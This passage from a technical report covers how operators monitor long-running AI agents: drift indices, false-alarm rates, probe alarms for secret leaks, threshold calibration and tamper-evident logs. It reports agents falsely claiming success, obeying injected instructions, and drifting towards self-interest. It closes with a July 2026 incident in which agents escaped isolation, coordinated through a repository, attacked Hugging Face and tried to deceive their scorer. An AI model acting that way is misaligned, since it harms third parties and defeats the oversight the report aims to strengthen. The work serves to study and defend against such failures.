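| The agent abruptly switches goal | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
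| A tool result contains malformed data | 5–50% |
| The agent receives the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor detects changes in the agent's behavior much better than errors in the content the agent reads. Adding the nine content numbers raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% in a pooled comparison. The monitor still could not detect a wrong but plausible number, because nothing in the telemetry distinguishes it from a correct one.

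Detection also depends on how long the agent keeps running after the fault begins. When an episode ended within three steps of the fault, the echo-state network's detection rate was 9 points higher than that of Mahalanobis distance. With nine or more steps, the lead was 40 points, because the cumulative sum had time to build up. On AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of agent failures, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of their onset. The detector ranked AFTraj-2K episodes fairly well (AUROC 0.745) but caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

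When an agent runs for weeks, a cumulative sum has far more time to add up small errors, but in Dubey's experiments every detector that relied on step-by-step surprise missed slow goal drift. As with the moving baseline, a network that predicts each step from recent ones can also predict a gradual change, so little error accumulates. A measure of how consistent the agent's trajectory, its whole sequence of steps, was with itself detected slow drift, but only weakly. Dubey's episodes were far shorter than a run of weeks.

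False alarms were the larger practical problem.

- On ordinary runs, the monitor flagged 11 of 63 healthy episodes, or 17%, and caught 54% of failures.
- On runs with natural failures and a high randomness setting, it flagged 36% of healthy episodes, even with a baseline from the same setting. It caught one of three fabrications.
- A monitor calibrated on a Qwen agent flagged 75% of healthy episodes from a Llama agent with matching tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Recalibration on the Llama agent raised this to 0.885.

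Like a probe, then, such a monitor may need recalibrating when the model changes, in this case on healthy episodes from the new version.

Simple checks did better where they applied. One check used the tool results an agent had received to recompute the total it reported. On the same ordinary runs, this check caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy episodes. Adding a second check, that the agent had made every call the task required, raised detection to 96%. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so 120 later episodes provide a fairer test. In those, the two checks together caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms among 64 healthy episodes. Checks like these need tasks with a known structure, and much of a coding agent's work has no total to recompute.

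Dubey also tested a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. It caught 55% of failures with 5% false alarms, whereas the original plan for passing doubtful cases to a judge had assumed 90% and 2%. At the measured rates, the plan recovered only 43% of what judging every step would have detected, instead of the 82% expected under the assumed rates. Both recovery figures come from simulated telemetry with failure signatures that Dubey designed, and Dubey doesn't use them to make claims about deployment.

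The repair experiment rolled 55 failed episodes back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, then reran them with different hints.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures repaired | p-value against a plain retry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, just a fresh attempt | 16% | |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% | 0.0005 |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% | 0.035 |
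| The finding, including the values | 36% | 0.019 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 |
| An adaptive mix | 21% | 0.61 |

A plain retry fixes some failures by luck, so it is the right comparison. The calculator and the adaptive mix did not clearly beat it. Five comparisons give five chances of a lucky result, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the usual 0.05 limit to 0.01. Naming the failed check was the only method that met this limit. Giving the agent the finding did no better, although 26 of the 55 hints contained the correct total.

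The 45% also doesn't show that drift alarms lead to repairs, because the simple checks selected these episodes. In a separate test of 25 live episodes, every behavioural alarm led to a repair attempt, but retries fixed only four of the five goal drift cases and none of the other failures. Retrying a broken tool returns the same broken result. The alarm was still useful for loops, which ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

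### Agent-drift indices and what they rest on

Rath proposes a single number, the Agent Stability Index, to track drift over months. The index combines twelve measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | similarity of outputs, stability of reasoning, calibration of confidence |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | choice of tools, order of calls, parameter values |
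| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | agreement, handoffs, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | output length, new kinds of error, human interventions |

The harness calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. The weights make the index insensitive to a change in one area. If all three tool measures fell to 0 and everything else stayed at 1, the index would be exactly 0.75 and the harness would not report drift. If a human had to override every interaction and nothing else changed, the index would be about 0.93. Kaplan found the same weakness in practice, where a single score across all the tests would have missed a real change that affected only some of them.

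Rath's results all come from 847 simulated workflows. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, a relative fall of 42%. The claimed benefits of three remedies come from the same simulations. The limitations section refers to data from financial services and to observations over 18 months, which could give the impression that Rath monitored real systems, but the methods section describes only a simulation of agents with the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and Claude models. The rise in human interventions among drifting systems is also partly circular, because human interventions are one of the twelve measures that define drift. The index is a reasonable list of signals to consider, but its figures are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

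Other work has measured real models, mostly in artificial settings. *Technical Report* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time and measures it against a neutral baseline. Every agent in the evaluation drifted more in long tasks that required it to adapt and put it under adversarial pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) finds that more recent models largely resist such pressure when they manage a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. But when they take over a context in which a weaker agent has already drifted, they often adopt its drift. This matters when an agent switches to a better model partway through a run, because the new model inherits the old one's history.

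*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) proposes aging curves, which track how well an agent performs on the same knowledge as its sessions accumulate. An operator could do something similar by asking the repository agent the same twenty questions about its project every week. If she changed the questions, she couldn't tell whether a lower score came from weaker memory or harder questions.

Operators can still miss drift when they ask an agent the same questions repeatedly. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and tested them for self-interest, acceptance of oversight and compliance with harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, both the answers and the internal activations shifted as the harmful share grew. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, the activations shifted similarly, but the answers barely changed until 90% of the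 advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily with the harmful share. An operator who tests an agent with full reasoning could miss a change that appears when someone shortens the reasoning to save money. Kaplan caused this drift by retraining the models, so the result is most relevant to model updates, not to what an agent accumulates in its memory.

### When quality measures stay normal

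Even a detector that works perfectly will miss a failure that doesn't change its signals. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested for this kind of failure in three models, using 100-turn dialogues in which the model tracks something such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reports new events and asks a question with an exact answer. In all three models, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in dialogues where the questions never became harder. Given a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole history, the models scored 65% to 71% over turns 21 to 100.

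For GPT-4o-mini, Şenol also measured the quality of the replies without reference to the right answers.

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability: similarity of the wording across repeated samples | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence: absence of contradictions between steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency: agreement of the answers across repeated samples | 0.79 | 0.64 |

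Stability rose while accuracy collapsed, so an alarm for falling stability would never have gone off. Şenol's explanation is that a model that has adopted a wrong total can reason from it coherently and repeatedly. Consistency did fall, but slowly, and mostly after accuracy had already dropped.

Şenol ran five standard detectors, including the cumulative sum, on these measures. The baseline dialogues were failing from the start, so most configurations had no accuracy threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. On the other measures, the detectors caught at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns. With correct state summaries, the early failures disappeared, but thresholds set on one model still worked poorly on the others.

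Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose a monitor averages n independent right-or-wrong answers. To detect a fall in accuracy 80% of the time with 5% false alarms, the fall must be at least

(1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁)/√n,

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the change. If accuracy starts at 80% and the monitor averages 20 answers, the smallest detectable fall is 24 points. Pooling six dialogues reduces it to 10 points, and pooling eighteen to 5. In simulations of the actual detectors, the corresponding falls were about 50, 20 and 10 points. An operator with many copies of an agent can therefore pool their readings, while an operator with one agent has to wait longer or accept that she will miss small changes.

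Şenol's models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and the benchmark's hardest questions were too easy for Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model. Stronger models might keep track for much longer, but that wouldn't make stability a better measure of whether they are right.

Teeple's *The Three Ways Persistent Agents Die Slowly* gives a less rigorous example of the same problem in a real persistent agent that chooses its own topics to explore. During a soak test, a long run meant to expose slow failures, the agent explored the same domain twelve times in a row. Each exploration left open questions, which the software recorded as gaps in the agent's knowledge, and those gaps led the agent back to the same domain. The range of topics collapsed, but the measures of coherence and quality stayed normal and no alarm went off.

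This is one developer's undated account of a private system, with no published data, so it can't show how common such loops are. The mechanism is plausible, though, and counting the distinct domains in the last twelve explorations would have exposed the loop. This run covered one domain, where a healthy run might cover eight. Whether that is a fault depends on the task, since an operator might have asked for a thorough study of one domain.

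Teeple added a gate against repeated domains, and the next run broke the pattern. The agent can't read any of the new measurements, because Teeple expects it would otherwise try to look good on them. Brady made the opposite choice in Springdrift, which puts the agent's vital signs in its prompt. Neither developer has published a comparison of the two approaches.

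## When a signal justifies an alarm

A score becomes an alarm when an operator chooses a threshold and decides what happens when the score crosses it. The harness might pause the repository agent, page the maintainer, or add the step to a list that she reads on Friday. In each case, a false alarm wastes her time or delays the agent's work. A detector that separates good runs from bad ones very well in a study can therefore still be unusable, because any threshold low enough to catch many bad runs would also produce too many false alarms.

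### Three claims about a signal

Gao, whose argument about the limits of activations appeared earlier, separates three claims that people often treat as one.

- The property can be read from the signal. To show this, a researcher needs a probe that ranks new cases better than chance.
- The signal predicts better than what the operator could already see. This takes a rival monitor that gets the text available at the same moment, and a gain over it that is larger than statistical noise.
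- An alarm set on the signal works at a false-alarm rate the operator can afford. This takes a threshold chosen on separate data, measured rates of false alarms and detections on new data, and enough harmful cases to measure them with.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent holds a secret, such as a deploy token, and has orders never to share it. A second agent keeps asking for it, for up to 20 rounds. On each call, just before the model writes its output, a linear probe scores the risk that the output will leak the secret.

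On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, an open model, the probe's AUROC was 0.98, so it could clearly detect the coming leak from the activations. It is much less clear that the activations predict leaks better than the text does, because a simple classifier that counts words, trained on the same labelled calls, reached 0.96, and the difference was within noise.

The third claim depends on what the alarm does. Raghav first set the threshold so that the probe would flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asks for the secret. The probe then caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused throughout. Those rates may be fine if a flag only sends one call to a reviewer. If a flag halts the agent, and the operator will accept halting only about one in twenty refusing episodes, the threshold has to be stricter, and the probe then catches 26% of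 the leaking episodes. That figure is a little optimistic because Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes.

### Eight things a claim must fix

According to Gao, a statement such as "this monitor detects unsafe actions" has no definite meaning until someone specifies eight things. Gao calls this list a contract. The right-hand column fills in the contract for a possible alarm on the repository agent.

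| Item | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | what the monitor predicts | the next tool call deletes something the maintainer wants to keep |
| Observability | what a monitor without activations could see at that moment | the transcript and the memory files |
| Identity | what must not appear in both the training and the test data | the same repository or task |
| Timing | when the monitor reads the signal | before the tool call runs |
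| Unit | what one alarm is counted against | a three-week run |
| Comparator | the rival that the monitor has to beat | a text classifier trained on the same steps |
| Calibration | the harmless data and the rule that set the threshold | the highest score in 59 harmless runs |
| Cost | computing, delay, review time and the harm of a needless stop | ten minutes of the maintainer's time, and a paused agent |

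Changing any row changes the claim, and the new claim needs its own evidence. For example, when Raghav changed the timing by using the probe to predict leaks in the next call instead of the current one, its AUROC on the development episodes fell from 0.96 to 0.75.

The choice of baseline can make a signal look much better than it is. Raghav also tested a commercial text monitor that had not been trained on the labelled calls. It caught 26% of leaking calls, while the probe caught 82% at about the same flag rate. If that had been the only comparison, activations would have seemed essential, but the word-counting classifier's results show that most of the probe's advantage came from training on labels.

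A probe can also detect something slightly different from what its name suggests. In new episodes where the operator allowed the agent to share the value, the probe still flagged nearly every disclosure that came right after the agent read the file. It apparently detects that the agent is about to disclose something, mostly regardless of whether the rules forbid it.

Studies rarely measure the downside of acting on an alarm, and Gao doesn't either. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for robots, is an exception. In one setting, stopping the robot on an alarm was worthwhile only if the false alarm rate stayed below about 1%, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

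### False alarms over a long run

Let p be the chance that a harmless step sets off an alarm. If the steps are independent, the chance that n harmless steps all pass quietly is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a rate of 5% per step, ten steps give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, and twenty steps give 64.2%.

Suppose the repository agent takes 200 steps a day (fewer than in the storage example above), or 4,200 over a three-week run.

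| False-alarm rate per step | Chance of a false alarm in a day | Chance of a false alarm in a run | Average number of false alarms in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 210 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 98.5% | 4.2 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 34% | 0.42 |
| 0.0012% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.05 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would produce a false alarm in nearly every run, even though it would be an excellent result in most of the studies described so far. To keep the share of runs with a false alarm at 5%, the monitor can raise at most one false alarm in about 82,000 steps on average.

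Real steps aren't independent, because an agent carries its context and memory from one step to the next. A harmless but odd note in memory can raise the score every time the agent loads it. False alarms then cluster in a few runs, and fewer runs have any. If the steps of a run either all trigger the alarm or none do, the rate per run is p. At the other extreme, false alarms are spread over as many runs as possible, and the rate per run is np, capped at 100%. Gao points out that without knowing the dependence, one can say only that the rate lies between these limits. For the repository agent at 0.1% per step, the range is 0.1% to 100%.

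In Raghav's data, refusing episodes had a median of 23 scored calls. If false alarms were independent, a 5% rate per call would produce at least one in about 69% of these episodes. The actual share was 59%, so clustering helped, but most episodes still had a false alarm. How strong the clustering would be in a run of thousands of steps is unknown.

The average number of false alarms, in the last column, is n times p regardless of clustering, provided p is the average rate over the steps.

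The safest approach is to measure the false-alarm rate per run directly. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count a harmless sequence as a false alarm if any step in it crosses the threshold. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) set the threshold from the highest score in each successful run. Measuring whole runs accounts for any dependence between steps, but the calibration runs need to be as long as the real ones. A threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate on one-week runs would give about 14% on three-week runs if the weeks were independent.

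Sadhuka and colleagues also describe a test whose false-alarm bound holds for a run of any length. After each step, the test divides the probability of the scores so far in a failing run by their probability in a successful run. In successful runs, this ratio starts at 1 and has no tendency to rise, however many steps follow. By Ville's inequality, the ratio ever reaches 20 in at most one successful run in twenty, so raising the alarm at 20 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

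Nobody knows the two probabilities, so the software has to estimate them from past runs. With estimated ratios, a variant of this rule exceeded its false-alarm budget on two of the three datasets in the main comparison. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore returned to setting the threshold from the highest value in each run, but kept the ratio as the score. On a question-answering dataset with a false-alarm budget of 40%, this caught 78% of failing runs, compared with 36% when the same procedure used the raw scores. A 40% budget is far too generous for most operators. The method also trains a separate classifier for each step position, which is practical for a run of ten steps, but it's hard to see how it would work for 4,200.

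### How many harmless runs a threshold needs

Suppose the operator records the highest score in each of m harmless runs and puts the threshold at the highest of them all. She wants no more than a share α of future harmless runs to exceed it. The threshold is too low only if all m calibration runs happened to fall in the lower 1 − α of the distribution of scores, and the probability of that is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. If she accepts a probability δ of ending up with a bad threshold, she needs (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, or

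m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With α and δ both at 5%, this gives 58.4, so she needs 59 independent harmless runs. With δ unchanged, she would need 29 runs for a 10% false-alarm rate and 299 for a 1% rate. Gao gives this formula, as do Sadhuka and colleagues, and in both methods the monitor sets no threshold if there are too few runs. By the same arithmetic, twelve quiet runs can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 22%.

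For one repository agent, 59 three-week runs take 3.4 years. The model will have changed several times by then, and each change may make the old scores useless for predicting new ones. Fifty-nine copies running in parallel could finish in three weeks, but copies that share a repository and a memory file are not independent.

Counting steps instead of runs doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. Establishing a rate of 0.0012% per step takes about 245,000 independent harmless steps, which is again about 59 runs' worth. The two counts match because (1 − p)⁴²⁰⁰ equals 1 − α, so the number of steps required is 4,200 times the number of runs, apart from rounding. Steps within a run also aren't independent, so 245,000 steps from a handful of runs would provide much less evidence than 245,000 independent steps.

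The operator can use fewer runs if she accepts a weaker guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish control with high probability, which the formula above gives, from control on average. If 19 harmless runs and a new harmless run all come from the same distribution, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 5% chance of exceeding the other 19. That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets she might have drawn. For the particular set she has, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that her true false-alarm rate is above 5%.

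Even the smaller numbers of runs are hard to collect from systems that run for a long time. In *ConfGuard* (2026), a study of agents that predict machine maintenance, one of the industrial datasets had two trajectories, but the paper's guarantee needed 19. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had five calibration runs on a real robot, too few to set a 10% threshold, so it reports no false-alarm rate for that robot.

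With only the minimum number of harmless runs, the threshold has to be the highest score among them, and one unusual run can raise it above the scores of most harmful cases. More runs allow a lower threshold. With 372 harmless units, one of Gao's monitors could use the twelfth-highest score and still certify a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Budgets per day

If the maintainer only has to look at one step when an alarm goes off, she may care about how often false alarms happen rather than whether a three-week run contains one. She might accept one a week, which is one in 1,400 steps, or about 0.07% per step. That is nearly sixty times as many false alarms as a 5% rate per run allows. The average number of alarms doesn't depend on whether they cluster, so she can estimate her workload without knowing how the steps are related.

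A daily rate also shortens calibration. To certify that no more than 5% of harmless days contain a false alarm, she needs 59 harmless days rather than 59 runs. The days should come from different runs, or at least be far apart, because the agent's memory changes little from one day to the next.

A false-alarm budget of 5% per day is too loose for an alarm that shuts the agent down. If days are independent, a harmless three-week run has a 66% chance of being ended early by a false alarm. Raghav therefore recommends two thresholds: a low one that sends single calls to review, and a strict one, set per episode, that halts the agent. The strict threshold must be set on episodes that the probe wasn't trained on. When Raghav set it on the training episodes, it halted 29% of refusing test episodes instead of about 5%.

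A budget in days also assumes a steady pace. If the agent goes from 200 steps a day to 2,000, the maintainer gets ten times as many alarms from the same monitor. The effect is more drastic for monitors with a running total that decays with clock time. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) reports that such a monitor ends up either always in alarm or always silent, depending on the time between the agent's actions, and that a tenfold change in this time is enough to switch it from one to the other. The time between actions can easily vary that much, from a few seconds in a fast loop of tool calls to several minutes when a human has to approve each one.

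### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao applied the contract to four existing or new test settings. In each, one monitor used what was visible without activations, one used activations, and a joint monitor used both. Gao set all thresholds at 95% confidence using separate harmless data.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Harmless calibration units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | whether an input is high-stakes | one input | 69 |
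| LASR | whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it has written anything | one request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out an injected instruction | one security case, with ten attempts | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a browser agent will fail its task | one task template | 23 |

The target in the LASR setting is a refusal, which isn't harmful, so "detected" in the next table means only that the monitor flagged the event it was meant to predict.

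| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms / detected at the 5% setting | False alarms / detected at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, no activations | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.8% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| LASR, no activations | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, no activations | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
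| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, activations averaged over the prompt | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, joint | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations clearly helped in the first two settings. At the 5% setting, they raised detection by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and by 11 on LASR, both well outside the margin of error. At the 10% setting, the gain on Models Under Pressure could be noise. However, 207 of the 969 requests in the LASR test set also occurred in the training data. When Gao excluded them, the LASR gain at the 5% setting was 8 points.

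In AgentDojo, the monitor scored the agent right after it received a tool result containing an injected instruction. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the score crossed the threshold in any run where the agent behaved safely, and as a detection if the score crossed it in any run where the agent obeyed the injection. Seventy-five cases had at least one safe run and 38 had at least one unsafe run, including 31 cases that had both.

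The monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% setting. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out. For example, if five of 100 harmless cases score above all 38 harmful ones and the other 95 score below them, a random harmful case outranks a random harmless one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold that flags fewer than five of the harmless cases misses every harmful one. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while an alarm uses one, usually near the top of the range, where a few unusual harmless cases can make it miss many harmful ones.

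Part of the contrast also arises because the 0.92 is measured per attempt and the zero per case. Each case has ten attempts, so a harmless case has ten chances to score high. The monitors for which Gao reports an AUROC per case scored only about 0.8. With one attempt per case, the monitor without activations detected 36% at the 5% setting, compared with 5% for ten attempts. Gao made that comparison afterwards, using 14 harmful cases, so the exact figure means little, but it shows that the unit strongly affects the result.

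At the 10% setting, the main activation monitor's threshold failed on the test cases. Calibration had put the monitor's false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but the test rate was 18.7% (14 of 75 cases). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result that bad would have had a probability of about 0.2%. Both sets came from the same benchmark but had different user tasks. A long-lived agent that moves from fixing bugs to writing documentation goes through a bigger change than the one between these two sets.

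The pooled rates also don't show how the alarms were distributed across tasks. At the 5% setting, all of the monitors' correct detections were in one group of tasks, which simulates the chat program Slack. The monitor without activations had a false-alarm rate of 14.3% in that group, compared with 2.7% overall.

The alarm was never tested on ST-WebAgentBench because the benchmark had only 23 harmless calibration units, and even a 10% false-alarm rate requires 29. With too few units, the procedure sets no threshold, so the monitor can't raise an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention, because a false-alarm rate of zero would look like a success.

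Gao concludes that Models Under Pressure and LASR support the claim that activations add something to the chosen baseline, while the other two settings show only that the property can be read. None of the four supports the claim of a working alarm, partly because a requirement set before the thresholds were analyzed was that a monitor detect at least 80% of positive cases at both threshold settings. Gao doesn't present 80% as a universal standard, and many operators would be glad to have a monitor that catches 64% of high-stakes inputs with a false alarm rate below 1%.

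One side experiment suggests that developers may be training their probes for the wrong objective. Gao retrained the LASR probe specifically to perform well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81.1% instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. This evidence is only tentative, because retraining for the 5% setting made detection much worse and Gao had already seen the test results.

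The audit has a single author, and the monitored agents in AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench ran on one 7-billion-parameter model, which is very small by the standards of late 2026. Both tests fell short of the minimum size Gao had set in advance. AgentDojo had 38 harmful cases instead of 40, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 harmless templates instead of 29. The other two analyses used benchmarks whose earlier results Gao had already seen. These limits don't affect the arithmetic about units and calibration, which holds for any model, but they mean the audit can't show how often activation alarms fail in general.

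### Alarms that kept to their budget

Alarms on whole runs can work. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent that operated a desktop computer in 361 benchmark tasks and failed 71 of them. The monitor uses only data available to the harness, such as token counts, repeated screens, and phrases like "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning. It feeds the deviations into a cumulative sum like the one described in the last section and sets the alarm threshold using successful runs.

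With a false-alarm budget of 10% per run, the alarm went off in 6.6% of successful runs and in 42.3% of failed ones, typically 31 steps before the end. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the test 200 times with fresh splits of the successful runs, the false-alarm rate exceeded the budget in 4.5% of the repetitions, close to the 5% that the method allows. A simpler alarm that only added up tokens caught 34% of failed runs, compared with 41% for the full monitor in these repetitions. The comparison favours the simpler alarm, because its false-alarm rate was measured on the same successful runs that were used to set its threshold, while the full monitor's was measured on fresh ones.

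These runs had at most 100 steps, and the alarm worked because many failing runs continued for a long time without progress. It caught none of the failures in document editing or media playback, where the agent made a quick mistake and confidently declared success. The deletion of `release-2.3` was also a quick, quiet failure. The guarantee no longer held once the agent changed. After a stronger model took over planning, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled.

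In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on agents' traces to predict failure. With false alarms nominally limited to 10% of successful runs, it caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two older methods caught at least 81% on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, when there was little left to save. Reports of per-run detection rates should therefore include lead times.

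### Where the ground truth comes from

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which runs were harmful. Researchers determine this in several ways, each with its own kind of error.

Researchers can plant the harm themselves. Dubey injected faults into running episodes, and Raghav planted random strings as secrets and searched the outputs for them. These labels take little work to produce, are nearly exact, and show when the trouble began. But Raghav's method mislabeled two episodes as leaks when the agent had only written the secret back into the protected file, which the rule allowed. A bigger concern is that planted harm may not resemble real harm. An ordinary text filter would have caught every one of Raghav's leaks, so an operator wouldn't need a probe to catch them.

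Benchmarks label whole runs by checking whether the agent completed its task. These labels don't depend on the agent's own account, which matters because 64 of the 71 failed runs in Kumar and colleagues' study ended with a claim of success. However, an agent can break a rule and still complete its task. Huang and colleagues checked runs from a customer-service benchmark against five rules for tool use and found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successful.

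Labelling a harmful run as harmless can set the threshold too high. Suppose the operator sets it at the highest score among 59 supposedly harmless runs. If one of them was in fact harmful and the monitor correctly gave it the highest score, the monitor will not raise an alarm for similar runs that score the same or lower. At the rate Huang and colleagues found, 59 runs would contain four or five such labelling mistakes.

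Reviewed incidents come closest to what the operator wants to know, but they are few and include only what somebody noticed. Wu's study of a personal assistant, for example, has 22. Reviewers may also disagree. Earlier work by Modgil, summarised in *Bistable by Construction*, found that the moment when a human would step in is an unreliable label.

For a long-lived agent, the correct label may arrive late. Every automatic check would label day 19 of the repository agent's run harmless, and that label would stand until the customer on version 2.3 asked for a fix. An operator who calibrates on recent runs should first allow time for complaints.

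### When harm is rare

Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of harmful runs with a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 runs, 10 are harmful and the monitor catches 8. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless runs, which is about 500. Only 8 of the roughly 508 alarms, or 1.6%, are true. A maintainer who investigates every alarm will find about 62 false alarms for each true one, and will probably stop checking them.

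The detection rate hardly matters here. Even with perfect detection, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate would be right in only 2% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of 0.08%. By the formula above, certifying that rate would take about 3,700 independent harmless runs.

People who build intrusion detectors for computer networks have long known about this problem. In a 2000 paper, Stefan Axelsson argued that detecting intrusions requires a very low false-alarm rate. Erbacher (2022) revisited that paper in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low the rate has to be.

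The effect is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so much harm. In Raghav's test episodes, about 2% of the scored calls were leaks, and 24% of the flagged calls were actual leaks. If only one call in 10,000 were a leak, and the monitor kept the same detection rate and flagged 5.5% of harmless calls, about one flag in 670 would be correct. No study cited here measures how often long-lived agents do serious harm in ordinary use, so an operator can't yet calculate what share of her own agent's flags would be correct. She can only calculate it for a few plausible rates of harm and judge whether the alarm would be tolerable at each rate.

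Exact checks can justify an alarm more easily than scores can, because they have no threshold to calibrate. For example, comparing the permission epoch of a stored note with the current one gives a false alarm only if the records are wrong. The operator still has to test such a check, because its code or inputs can be faulty. Dubey's checks of recomputed totals and required calls gave no false alarms in 64 new healthy episodes, which is just enough to put the false-alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

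## Whether the record itself can be trusted

A check that compares two permission epochs is reliable only if both numbers are correct. If the log contains a false entry, the check can pass and the agent will delete the branch anyway. Replay, drift measurements and calibrated alarms also depend on the log being accurate. Four properties determine how far an operator can rely on the log.

- **Completeness:** the log contains every event of the kinds that the operator expects it to contain.
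- **Authenticity:** each entry comes from the source and the event it names. An entry labelled as output of the test suite came from a run of the test suite.
- **Integrity after writing:** nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the logger wrote them.
- **Independence:** the agent can't influence what the recorder writes, or whether it writes at all.

A log can have some of these properties without the others. A network recorder that drops one packet in ten may be fully independent of the agent, but its log is incomplete. A file that the agent writes about its own work might be complete and unaltered, but it is not independent. Independence makes the other three properties harder for the agent to break, though an independent recorder can still fail on its own.

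### A hash chain on three log entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one character gives a completely different one. For a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string. In a hash chain, the logger hashes each new entry together with the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

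| Entry | Text | What the logger hashes | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, test suite: 212 passed | entry 1 | `7c1e` |
| 2 | 14:03, delete `release-2.3`: deleted | `7c1e` and entry 2 | `a93b` |
| 3 | 14:05, report to maintainer: removed six stale branches | `a93b` and entry 3 | `04d8` |

Suppose somebody removes entry 2 a week later to hide the deletion. An auditor who recomputes the chain now hashes `7c1e` with entry 3, and the result isn't `04d8`. Editing entry 1 has a similar effect, because it changes that entry's hash and every later one.

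Someone who can rewrite the whole file can get around this by removing entry 2 and recalculating the hashes that follow. Removing entry 3 is even easier, since no later hash depends on it. The auditor can catch both if she keeps a copy of the latest hash, `04d8`, where the attacker can't reach it. An append-only store, which accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones, gives similar protection as long as the attacker doesn't control it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the Agent Flight Recorder, a system that chains an agent's actions with hashes and can publish summary hashes on a public ledger. On synthetic data, the system detected edits, deletions and reordering.

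Suppose the test suite never ran, and something else passed the line "212 passed" to the logger. The logger hashes the false line correctly, and every later audit succeeds because the text still matches what the logger wrote at 14:02. The hash chain can show whether an entry has changed since it was written, but not whether it came from its claimed source.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

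In July 2026, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal software repository, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it.

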